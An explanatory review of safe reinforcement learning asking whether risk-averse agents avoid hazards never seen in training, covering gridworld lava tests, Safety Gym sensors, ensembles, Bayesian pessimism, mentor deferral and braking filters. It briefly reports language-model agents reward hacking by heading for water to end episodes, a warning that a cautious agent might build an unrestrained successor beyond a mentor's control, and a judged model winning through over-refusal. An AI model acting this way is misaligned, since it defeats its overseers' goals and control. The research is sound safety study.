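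Telling the agent about such differences isn't always enough. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* compares training under fixed physics with training under physics that changed every episode, using six safe-learning algorithms that received the true physics parameters. For the Point robot, varying the physics reduced the return from 25.87 to 16.49 and increased the cost from 18.0 to 38.4. The agents had to learn a different safe behaviour for each set of parameters, which is harder than learning one. Two of the six algorithms, PPO-Saute and TRPO-Saute, try to keep every episode within the cost limit, not just the average, but the paper combines their results with the others'.

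Shields can respond to new conditions as they arise, but they depend on predictions that may be wrong. In the budget-shield experiment, prediction errors were larger on HalfCheetah than on the other four tasks, which may be why the agent lost so much return there. In the diabetes simulator, the shield needs recent data that show how the patient responds. Kwon and colleagues point out that an unannounced meal or sudden stress could make its forecasts wrong.

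## Do agents avoid kinds of hazard they never met in training?

The safety tests covered so far moved familiar hazards or changed how the robot or patient responded. An agent may also meet a kind of hazard that was absent from training, such as a glass door for a robot trained among furniture. Whether the agent avoids it depends on what it learned from the hazards in training.

One hypothesis, general caution, is that the agent learned to avoid whatever is harmful or unfamiliar. The other, pattern avoidance, is that it learned only to avoid particular sensory patterns, such as a high reading from the hazard sensor. If general caution is correct, the agent will avoid a new hazard even if the hazard produces readings unlike those in training. If pattern avoidance is correct, the agent will avoid a new hazard only if the readings resemble those of a known one, and it will avoid a harmless object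 with similar readings just as much.

A trained policy usually can't observe the cost of its actions. So to avoid new kinds of hazard, an agent would have to either avoid everything unfamiliar, including harmless things, or rely on signs of danger that old and new hazards share, such as fast movement towards the robot.

### Familiar lava in new places

An easier test, which puts a familiar hazard in a new position, shows how reliably an agent learns to avoid even one hazard. It can't distinguish the two hypotheses, because both predict that the agent will avoid the hazard. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained risk-neutral deep Q-learning agents in a 5-by-5 grid with one goal and one square of lava. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, touching the lava lost 1, and running out of time at 50 steps earned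 nothing. They then tested the agents, without further learning, on new maps from the same generator. They counted running out of time as an acceptable failure and touching the lava as a catastrophe.

Ordinary deep Q-learning agents still went into the lava on some new maps after training on 1,000 maps. (The paper plots the catastrophe rates but doesn't list them.) If all 25 squares are free, there are 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 possible maps, so the agents had trained on about 7% of them. An agent that had learned never to step on a red square would need far fewer than 1,000.

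The agents stepped into lava even though they could see it. In one version, the agent saw the whole map. In the other, it had a 3-by-3 view and uncovered the map as it moved. Agents that saw the whole map reached the goal more often, but their catastrophe rates were similar. Even the small view shows the squares next to the agent, so a lack of information doesn't explain the catastrophes.

Kenton and colleagues reduced the number of catastrophes in two ways:

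- They trained nine networks separately and chose the action with the highest average value. If one network wrongly favours a step into the lava, the other eight can outweigh it.
- They trained a classifier on records of which actions had led into lava. When it predicts a catastrophe, the agent tries its next-best action, and the episode ends if no action passes.

The classifier also blocked some safe actions, which may be why agents that used it reached the goal less often than ordinary agents when trained on more than 100 maps. The ensemble's weakness is that networks trained on the same maps tend to share mistakes. If each of nine networks made a fatal mistake independently 10% of the time, a majority would make it less than 0.1% of the time, but shared mistakes make the real benefit smaller.

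Ensembles didn't help significantly in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava and trained five PPO agents, also risk-neutral, on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels. The five combined did slightly better than a single agent after training on 10 levels, and about the same after training on more.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is because the danger in CoinRun is delayed. In the grid, the agent touches the lava one step after choosing the wrong action. In CoinRun, it lands in the lava several steps after jumping and can't change course in the air, so a check on the next action would come too late. The five agents' value estimates support this explanation, because they predicted a catastrophe one step ahead much better than ten steps ahead. Disagreement between the agents improved the one-step predictions after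 training on 10 levels, but helped less with more training levels or a longer time window.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) made a harder version of the lava test, with only one training map. The agent crosses the lava by a bridge, and the test moves the bridge by one square. They describe two ways to pass. The agent can look for the lava and adjust its route as it goes, or it can plan a route that stays as far from the lava as possible, so that a small change doesn't matter. The second approach is risk-averse, but it protects the agent only from changes near the lava it knows about, not from a new hazard in the middle of the planned route.

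The two agents tested were A2C and Rainbow, an extension of deep Q-learning. Both are risk-neutral, although Rainbow learns the distribution of returns. With some tuning, both learned to earn the reward quite well, but they struggled to reach the highest return in the robustness tests, which include the lava map. With only one training map, an agent that memorises a sequence of moves earns as much as one that watches for lava, so training does not favour the safer method.

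An agent can even learn to approach a hazard. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning in these gridworlds. The models learned to do well on the lava test, but on an island surrounded by water, the smaller ones headed for the water as if it were the goal. They did so because the water, like the goal, ends the episode, and falling in quickly lost fewer points than wandering for a long time.

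### A separate sensor for each hazard

Safety-Gymnasium gives a robot separate lidar readings for each type of object, which limits what the robot can learn from one hazard about another. The original Safety Gym does the same, and its *engine.py* sets a reading to 0 when there is no object of that type in that direction. The code can provide vase readings in a room without vases, but it adds gremlin or pillar readings only if the room contains at least one object of that type. To test a robot on gremlins it has never met, an experimenter would have to reserve inputs for them that stay at zero throughout training.

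The weights on those inputs would learn nothing. Each unit i in the network's first layer calculates

zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ,

where xⱼ is an input and wᵢⱼ its weight. Training changes each weight in proportion to the gradient of the loss L,

∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂zᵢ) × xⱼ.

If xⱼ is always zero in training, the gradient for its weights is also zero, whatever the loss. A CVaR objective changes only the first factor of the gradient, so it can't train these weights either. They keep their random starting values unless the algorithm also shrinks all weights towards zero. CVaR can't take into account a hazard with zero probability in training, and these untrained weights are the result in the network.

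When a gremlin appears, the network multiplies its readings by these random weights. Suppose the robot has 76 inputs, 12 from its own motion sensors and 16 for each of four object types. A common default is to draw each starting weight from between −1/√76 and 1/√76, or about ±0.11. Safety Gym's default reading for an object at distance d is e^(−d), which is 0.37 at a distance of 1. That reading changes each first-layer sum by at most about 0.04, so the robot will probably behave almost as if the gremlin weren't there.

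If the robot does react, it is about as likely to turn towards the gremlin as away from it, and the direction can differ between training runs. A single run in which the robot turns away could therefore be mistaken for evidence of general caution. Even with five runs, all five robots would turn away by chance about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

Some programs also divide each input by its standard deviation during training. If an input was always zero in training, the divisor is close to zero, so a faint reading from a gremlin could become enormous. The robot might then spin, stop or speed up. Stopping would look cautious in the results, although the robot hadn't learned anything about gremlins.

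More detailed sensors can still separate obstacles by type. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (2022) customised Safety Gym so that the lidar captures object shapes, but the lidar still has a separate set of 64 readings for each obstacle type.

Moving a robot from level 1 to level 2 of Goal, where hitting vases starts to count as unsafe, doesn't show how it would treat an unfamiliar object. The robot already met a harmless vase at level 1, so if it hits vases at level 2, it is acting on what it learned there.

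### New hazards that look like old ones

The outcome could be very different if the new hazard shares a sensor with an old one. Safety-Gymnasium assigns each object to a group, and each group has its own lidar. If an experimenter put gremlins in the same group as hazards, a robot trained on hazards would receive familiar readings and would probably steer away from the gremlins, as well as from any harmless object in that group. In both cases the robot could be avoiding a familiar lidar pattern, so a low collision rate with gremlins wouldn't show general caution.

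The result is less clear with a camera, because every object appears in the same image and the network's response to a new object depends on how closely it resembles familiar ones. In Safety Gym's default colours, hazards are blue, gremlins are violet and the goal is green. In RGB values, the gremlins' violet is three times as far from the goal's green as from the hazards' blue. A robot that learned to avoid blue might avoid gremlins only because of their colour, and might drive into them if they were green.

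Two navigation studies show how much the result can depend on the obstacle, though neither tested risk-averse agents. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a navigation policy moved from furnished homes to scenes crowded with plain cylinders and cubes. It succeeded in 90.1% of 1,010 tasks, and the paper suggests that the policy's avoidance skills aren't strictly tied to particular object categories. However, the policy already had most of this ability before its reinforcement-learning stage, when it succeeded in 88.1%. The danger was also familiar despite the new shapes, because a cylinder blocks the way much as a chair does.

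*Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged Sensor Guided Contrastive Learning* (2026) moved a robot with a colour camera from simulation to the real world. In ten trials, the robot succeeded 60% of the time indoors and 40% outdoors, though ten trials are too few to establish a failure rate. Most failures were collisions with obstacles it had never seen. One such obstacle was a small square curb, which resembles the floor more than it resembles anything the robot had learned to avoid. The paper recommends more varied obstacles in training.

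Appearance can also mislead an agent when a familiar object's properties have changed. In *ASPECT* (2026), an ordinary, risk-neutral soft actor-critic agent learned to lift circles and squares of different weights. The test swapped the weights, making the circle the heavy one. The agent lifted only 2.8 objects on average and broke 4.6. This is consistent with an agent that decides how to handle an object by its shape. But nothing looked unfamiliar, so an agent that avoids only unfamiliar-looking things could have made the same mistake.

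### Has anyone tested risk-averse agents directly?

A literature search found no study that trained a CVaR or distributional agent on some types of hazard and tested it on others, but the search wasn't exhaustive. In the closest CVaR experiment it found, Wang and colleagues gave their robot more or larger obstacles but no new kinds. In their budget-shield experiment with average-cost agents, Kwon and colleagues moved familiar obstacles and likewise added no new kinds.

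*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) transfers a learned safety model from Button to Goal, both at level 1, after adjusting the inputs to match. This doesn't test new kinds of hazard, because the only unsafe objects in Goal at that level are hazard areas, which Button also contains. Transferring from Goal to Button would be more informative, because the robot would meet gremlins for the first time.

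The best evidence that a focus on the worst outcomes helps with unfamiliar dangers comes from language models. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) trained models to limit harmful responses, using CVaR and other measures that give extra weight to the most harmful ones. It then tested them on HarmBench, a set of requests not used in training and designed to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two responses was less harmful, and the CVaR model won more comparisons than it lost against Safe-RLHF, an earlier method that limits average harm.

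However, new requests don't necessarily involve new kinds of harm. A language model's training data covers most kinds of harm before safety training begins, whereas a robot that has never encountered a gremlin has no earlier training data about it. The judge also compared only harmlessness, so a model could win by refusing more often.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect learned rules about unacceptable behaviour to transfer between tasks more easily than other skills, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. This is a good reason to reuse a cost function when training a robot for a new job, but reusing it doesn't help a robot that has finished training and meets a new hazard during a test.

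### How to test for general caution

A direct test could use Safety-Gymnasium. The robot would train with hazards and vases, which both trigger a cost signal, and then meet pillars or gremlins without further learning. Pillars are the better first test because they stand still, so the robot can go around them as it goes around a hazard. Gremlins move in circles, so a robot might try to avoid one and still get hit. Repeating the experiment with different object types held out would show whether the result depends on the type chosen.

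The experiment needs five agents, all built on soft actor-critic:

| Agent | Purpose |
|---|---|
| CVaR limit on cost, α = 0.1 | The risk-averse agent under test |
| Average-cost limit (α = 1) | Shows what the focus on the worst episodes adds |
| Average-cost limit, set lower to match the CVaR agent's average training cost | Checks whether any stricter limit would do the same |
| No cost limit | Shows how often a robot hits things when it ignores safety |
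| CVaR limit, trained with the held-out type as well | Shows how well a robot can avoid it after practice |

The experimenter should train each agent at least ten times, because its response to an unused sensor is partly random. The test should also be repeated with three kinds of sensing: separate readings for the new object, readings it shares with hazards, and a camera. In the camera tests, the new object should appear in several colours, some closer to the hazards' and some closer to the goal's.

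Experimenters could measure avoidance by running each policy twice in the same rooms, once with the new object visible to the robot's sensors and once with it invisible. Safety-Gymnasium has a setting that hides an object from the lidar. If the robot hits an invisible pillar in 40 of 100 episodes and a visible one in 38, seeing the pillar prevented only 5% of collisions, but if it hits the visible one in 8, seeing it prevented 80%. This comparison also accounts for robots that have few collisions because they hardly move. Experimenters should still report reward and the cost from each type of object, which the simulator can record separately.

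The test also needs a harmless new object with a visible clue that it is harmless. A pillar with its cost switched off would look identical to a costly pillar, so the robot would treat the two the same way. In a camera version, all the costly objects in training could have stripes, whatever their shape, and all the harmless ones could be plain. The test would then introduce two new shapes, a costly one with stripes and a harmless one without.

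| What the robot avoids in the test | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| New objects with separate readings, in nearly every training run | General caution towards anything unfamiliar |
| The new striped shape but not the new plain one | Caution based on a shared sign of danger |
| Only objects that share a sensor or colour with old hazards | Pattern avoidance |
| No new objects | Pattern avoidance, with no useful resemblance |

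The second result would be weaker evidence of general caution than the first, because stripes are also a sensory pattern. It would show that the robot had generalised across shapes, but not that it could recognise danger without the stripes. If the CVaR agent and the matched average-cost agent avoided new objects equally well, the network or the stricter limit would explain the avoidance, not the focus on the worst episodes.

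The experiment could also test rare hazards separately from new ones. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) uses a gridworld in which 94% of lava squares are red, 5% are blue and 1% are purple. An experimenter could train separate agents with purple lava making up 5%, 1%, 0.1% or none of the lava, then test them all on maps where purple lava is common. If the CVaR agent does better than the average-cost agent when purple lava was rare in training, but not when there was none, its caution covers rare hazards but not new ones.

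## Can an agent be made more cautious when a situation is unfamiliar?

A robot could treat an object it has never encountered carefully if it could tell that the object was new. Optimising CVaR doesn't give an agent this ability, because CVaR penalises returns that vary by chance, and the returns an agent predicts in an unfamiliar situation may not vary at all. Other methods estimate how much the agent doesn't know, or check whether it could still get back to safety, and make it more cautious accordingly.

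### Why a learned distribution can miss the danger

Experience can reduce epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge) but not aleatoric uncertainty (chance). Rolling a die many times would show whether it is loaded, but the next roll would still be a matter of chance.

A distributional agent's critic learns only from the states and actions in its training data. Where the returns in that data vary widely, its quantiles spread out to match. In a state unlike any in the data, the network extrapolates the quantiles, and they can come out too high or too close together because training neither corrects them for such states nor makes them spread out.

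Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Learning to Be Cautious* that, in the extreme case where training rewards involve no chance, an agent averse only to chance has nothing to avoid, so it behaves like an agent that simply extrapolates. They didn't test this on distributional agents.

One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble of networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Training brings their predictions closer together in familiar situations but not in unfamiliar ones, so a difference between predictions suggests that a situation is new. A Bayesian agent instead assigns a probability to each possible model of the environment and updates these probabilities as it learns. The updated probabilities are called the posterior.

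Suppose a delivery robot can choose among three routes, one of which it has never tried. The predictions of its five networks agree for the two familiar routes. For the new route, each network predicts a return with no randomness, but the predictions are 9, 10, 8, 11 and −20. The middle columns below show what the robot would calculate with only the first network.

| Route | Predicted returns | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Lowest mean among five networks |
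|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and dry | Always 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Familiar and icy | 10 in 90% of trips, −10 in 10% | 8 | −10 | 8 |
| New | Always 9 | 9 | 9 | −20 |

A robot that maximises the first network's CVaR takes the new route, even with a smaller α. Automatic risk adaptation, which lowers α in unfamiliar states, can fail in the same way. A robot that maximises the lowest mean among the five networks avoids the new route but takes the icy one, because all five make similar predictions about the ice. To choose the dry route, the robot has to be averse to both kinds of uncertainty, for example by maximising the lowest CVaR among the five networks.

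### Separating chance from ignorance

*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* uses an inner risk measure for chance and an outer one for uncertainty about the environment. Its introductory example is a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but isn't sure how incomes are distributed.

Suppose two estimates are equally likely. The poorest 5% earn 10 each in one and 20 each in the other, and everyone else earns more than 20. Pooling the estimates and taking the CVaR at α = 0.05 gives 15. Calculating the CVaR within each estimate first, and then averaging over the worse half of the estimates, gives 10. The second calculation protects the poorest even if the lower estimate is right.

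The paper tests this idea on small problems, with agents that store a value for every state instead of using deep networks. In one problem, the agent sees how many of ten coins landed heads and can bet on whether the next total will be higher or lower. It gains 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong or the totals tie. Each coin lands heads 60% of the time. After seven heads, a bet on a lower total wins 62% of the time and gains 0.24 on average, so a risk-neutral agent bets. Over the worst half of outcomes, the same bet loses 0.53 on average, so an agent with an inner CVaR at α = 0.5 would abstain even if it knew the exact odds.

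The outer measure matters when the agent doesn't know the coins' biases. The researchers trained agents for 2,000 steps and tested their policies at each stage on coins with other biases. Using CVaR instead of the mean as the outer measure reduced the worst-case cost, but all the methods performed similarly with the widest range of biases.

This protection also fades as the agent learns. With enough data, the agent's posterior leaves it nearly certain about the training environment. The outer measure then has almost no uncertainty to act on, and both versions of the agent ended up with equally good policies. If the coins change after that, the agent is confident in beliefs that are now wrong. The paper suggests that stopping training early may improve robustness.

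### Learning when to ask for help

Mohammedalamen and colleagues wanted an agent to discover cautious behaviour without being told which actions are safe. In their first task, the agent sees an image of a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and earn 1 if correct and 0 if not. The eleventh, asking for help, always earns 0.25. After training, the agent has to respond to pictures of clothing or letters instead.

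They trained 2,000 networks to predict the rewards. Their algorithm repeatedly samples N of these networks, finds the k that give the current policy the lowest value, and improves the policy on those k. With k = 1 and N = 20, this roughly maximises CVaR at α = 0.05, taken over the networks' different predictions rather than over random outcomes. Every network learns to predict a reward of 0.25 for asking for help, whatever the image. Their predictions differ on which digit a boot resembles, so at least some of them predict a low reward for each guess.

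The table shows how often each agent asked for help when it worked out its response to one image at a time:

| Images | Agent using a single network | Cautious agent (1 of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar digits | Almost never | 2% |
| Clothing | About 2% | 89% |
| Letters | About 1% | 68% |

The cautious agent did much worse when it had to find one policy for all the images together, asking for help with only 29% of the clothing images and 6% of the letters. Here the algorithm looks for networks that are pessimistic on average over thousands of images, and these may not be the most pessimistic about any particular image.

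In a second task there was no help action, and choosing a higher digit earned more if correct but lost more if wrong. A random guess averaged −0.1 whichever digit was chosen. The more cautious agents chose low digits more often, where the stakes were smaller. In a third task, help was available only when a signal appeared. The cautious agents asked for it much more often than the others when it was available, and never when it wasn't.

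The last task was a driving game on a two-lane road with a ditch on each side. The car earned a reward of 1 for each space it moved forward and a penalty of twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches. When they appeared on the road, agents that ignored the uncertainty almost always drove at full speed, while the more cautious ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles. Some of the 2,000 networks had generalised from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road, and that was enough to make the cautious agents slow down.

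The driving game comes close to testing an unseen hazard, because nothing on the road had ever caused harm. But only the rewards were uncertain. The algorithm had an exact model of how the car and obstacles would move in the new environment, and it computed a new policy for that environment. A robot that uses a finished policy in an unknown room has a harder problem.

An ensemble might also help with the unused gremlin sensor described earlier. Each network would keep its own random weights for that sensor, so the networks' predictions would differ when a gremlin appeared. The differences could be too small to matter, though, because the readings are weak.

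### Cautious planning with an unfamiliar robot

The driving game had uncertain rewards but known physics. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) introduces CARL, a method for dealing with uncertain physics. CARL first trains an ensemble to predict the next state across many source environments, without information about how they differ. In a new environment, it simulates many possible outcomes of each candidate sequence of actions, chooses a sequence cautiously, carries out the first action and plans again. It keeps training the ensemble on what happens, so only the first episode is close to a zero-shot test.

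There are two versions. CARL (Reward) scores a sequence by its worst half of predicted outcomes, which is CVaR at α = 0.5 apart from a constant factor. CARL (State) uses

average reward − λ × Σ (share of networks that predict a catastrophe at each step),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This version needs training data that label which states are catastrophic, such as touching the edge of the road.

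The most useful comparison is with an agent that had the same varied training and also kept learning in the new environment, but planned for the best average reward. These are the results for CARL (State) in the test furthest from training, over ten runs:

| Task | Training | Test | CARL (State) compared with the same training without caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Length 0.4–0.8 | 2.5 | Higher reward, but both failed in nearly every episode |
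| Turning a corner in a car | Width 0.05–0.1 | 0.2 | Far fewer collisions, and the only method to complete the turn |
| HalfCheetah | One joint disabled | Front foot disabled | Reward about 1,400 against nearly 1,200, with fewer catastrophes |
| Rotating two balls in a robot hand | Size 0.026–0.027 | 0.029 | Higher reward and fewer drops |

The rewards are averages of each run's best episode, so they don't show how badly the other episodes went. The counts of catastrophes are better evidence about safety. The two cars had identical network weights, but the cautious one was visibly slower and took a wider turn, while the ordinary one clipped the corner.

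CARL (Reward) did less well. It improved the reward with the longest pole, but on HalfCheetah it reached only 750, well below the agent without caution, and dropped the balls more often. It had the same information as that agent and differed only in its pessimism. CARL (State) also had the catastrophe labels, so some of its advantage probably came from those labels.

### Proofs about events that have never happened

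The dual form of CVaR implies that a hazard with zero probability in training has no effect on the agent's choices. Cohen and Hutter (2020) avoid this problem in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* with a theoretical agent that gives some probability to every model in a very large class. The agent keeps enough of the most probable models to cover, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case return across those models. It sometimes defers to a mentor, which could be a person or a policy known to be safe. They prove that, with probability as close to 1 as desired, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will never be the first to cause a given event from a class fixed in advance.

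Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplify this design. The real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. If it gives a probability q to receiving −L from now on, the value of its situation is at most

1 − (L + 1)q.

A mentor takes over when the agent's estimate of the value falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, a q of 0.2% is enough to trigger this.

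The agent considers every environment that a computer program could describe. Some of these match everything it has seen so far but turn disastrous as soon as a particular event occurs. The agent can't rule them out beforehand, and it takes them more seriously if the event is simple to describe. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the agent never causes event E before a mentor does. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event. Each additional bit doubles the L required.

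The proof assumes that the real environment is among those the agent considers. Concluding that the agent avoids a catastrophe also requires assuming that no mentor would cause it. Ebtekar and Cohen separately prove that, if real rewards are never negative, the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor or better at almost every step, while needing the mentors less and less. This can take a long time. Under the schedule in their proof, with γ = 0.99, planned handovers alone would put a mentor in control about 70% of the time around step one million and 26% around step one billion.

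No computer could run this agent exactly, and there are no experiments yet. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

### Checking for room to stop

A robot can also be careful around new obstacles without measuring novelty. In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) gave a four-legged robot a filter that checks whether the robot could still brake safely. For each command, the filter predicts the robot's path over the next four seconds if it started to stop, and compares 20 points on that path with 120 lidar readings. If there is too little room, the filter changes the command only as much as its safety condition requires. The policy is a soft actor-critic agent trained with the filter on and without a CVaR objective.

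The robot trained on five simulated maps with round obstacles of one size. The test maps had more obstacles (low shift), narrower passages (medium shift), or different sizes, a square obstacle and even tighter gaps (high shift). Each success rate comes from 500 episodes:

| Method | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% |
| Filter that checks only current clearance | 69.0% | 48.4% | 33.8% |
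| Braking check with a standard optimiser | 99.4% | 75.0% | 67.4% |
| SAFTER | 98.8% | 88.6% | 61.4% |

Checking for room to brake clearly helped, but SAFTER's method of checking was the best only on the medium-shift map. On two real maps, with 30 trials on each, SAFTER succeeded in 73.3% and 76.7% of trials, while the best of the other methods tested there succeeded in 63.3% and 16.7%.

The filter works on new shapes because its designers made it treat anything the lidar detects as an obstacle, so the robot didn't have to learn this. The filter would therefore steer around a harmless clump of grass and ignore a hole that the lidar doesn't detect. Its mathematical guarantee also assumes continuous control and stationary obstacles, whereas the real filter updates ten times a second.

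The filter wasn't enough by itself, either; the policy had to learn to work with it. When Cinun and Hu kept the filter unchanged but left its corrections out of the gradient used to train the policy, success on the high-shift map fell from 61.4% to 6.2%.

### What the extra caution costs

False alarms can outnumber real ones when unfamiliar situations are rare. If one image in 100 showed clothing, about two thirds of the cautious agent's requests for help would concern ordinary digits, at the rates in the first digit task. In the task where help was sometimes available, the most cautious agent named 84% of familiar digits correctly when it could ask for help, compared with 99% for the version that averaged over all its sampled networks. The cautious agent asked for help with 10% of the familiar digits, and wrong answers made up most of the remaining gap.

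Cautious agents can also lose more money or take longer. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* tested agents on hedging stock options, using real prices from 2023 and 2024. The agent with a cautious outer measure lost 401 yuan on one option and 190 on another, while the agent that used the mean lost 96 and 99. Two options are too few to show how much caution typically costs. SAFTER's successful runs took 7% to 15% longer than those of the robot without a filter. Removing SAFTER's penalty for filter corrections raised success on the high-shift map to 76.2%, but the robot then ran out of time in 3.2% of runs. An agent that avoids everything new also misses harmless opportunities, a limitation that Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge in their own design.

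The novelty signal itself may not work. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained their networks on only 1% of the digits, making the algorithm more pessimistic no longer made the agent ask for help more often with unfamiliar images. The networks had too little data to learn that asking for help reliably earned a small reward. Networks can also agree on a wrong prediction, as with the shared mistakes that limited Kenton and colleagues' ensembles.

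Harmful situations can look familiar. When the cautious agent failed to ask for help with a letter, the letter usually resembled a digit, such as an o or an s. Here the agent lost only a small reward, but a robot could make the same mistake with a familiar-looking object that had become dangerous. The diabetes filter and adaptive shielding can detect this kind of hidden difference, but only after the patient or robot has responded unexpectedly.

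### Caution or more varied training?

More varied training avoids many of these drawbacks, because an agent that has practised with a hazard doesn't need to treat it as unknown. The CARL experiments are the best test of whether caution helps beyond that, since the agents with and without caution had the same varied training. Within the range of conditions they had trained on, the agent without caution earned high rewards with few catastrophes, and CARL (State) did slightly worse than other methods in the pole and driving tasks. Outside that range, the agent without caution got much worse at both tasks, and CARL (State) did better than it.

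Cinun and Hu didn't make this comparison. All the agents they trained in their own framework used the same five maps, so a robot without a filter might have done much better after training on hundreds of maps.

Varied training can also make caution more useful. Without the collisions in the ditch, the driving game's networks might still have made different predictions about obstacles on the road, but they would have had no basis for predicting harm.
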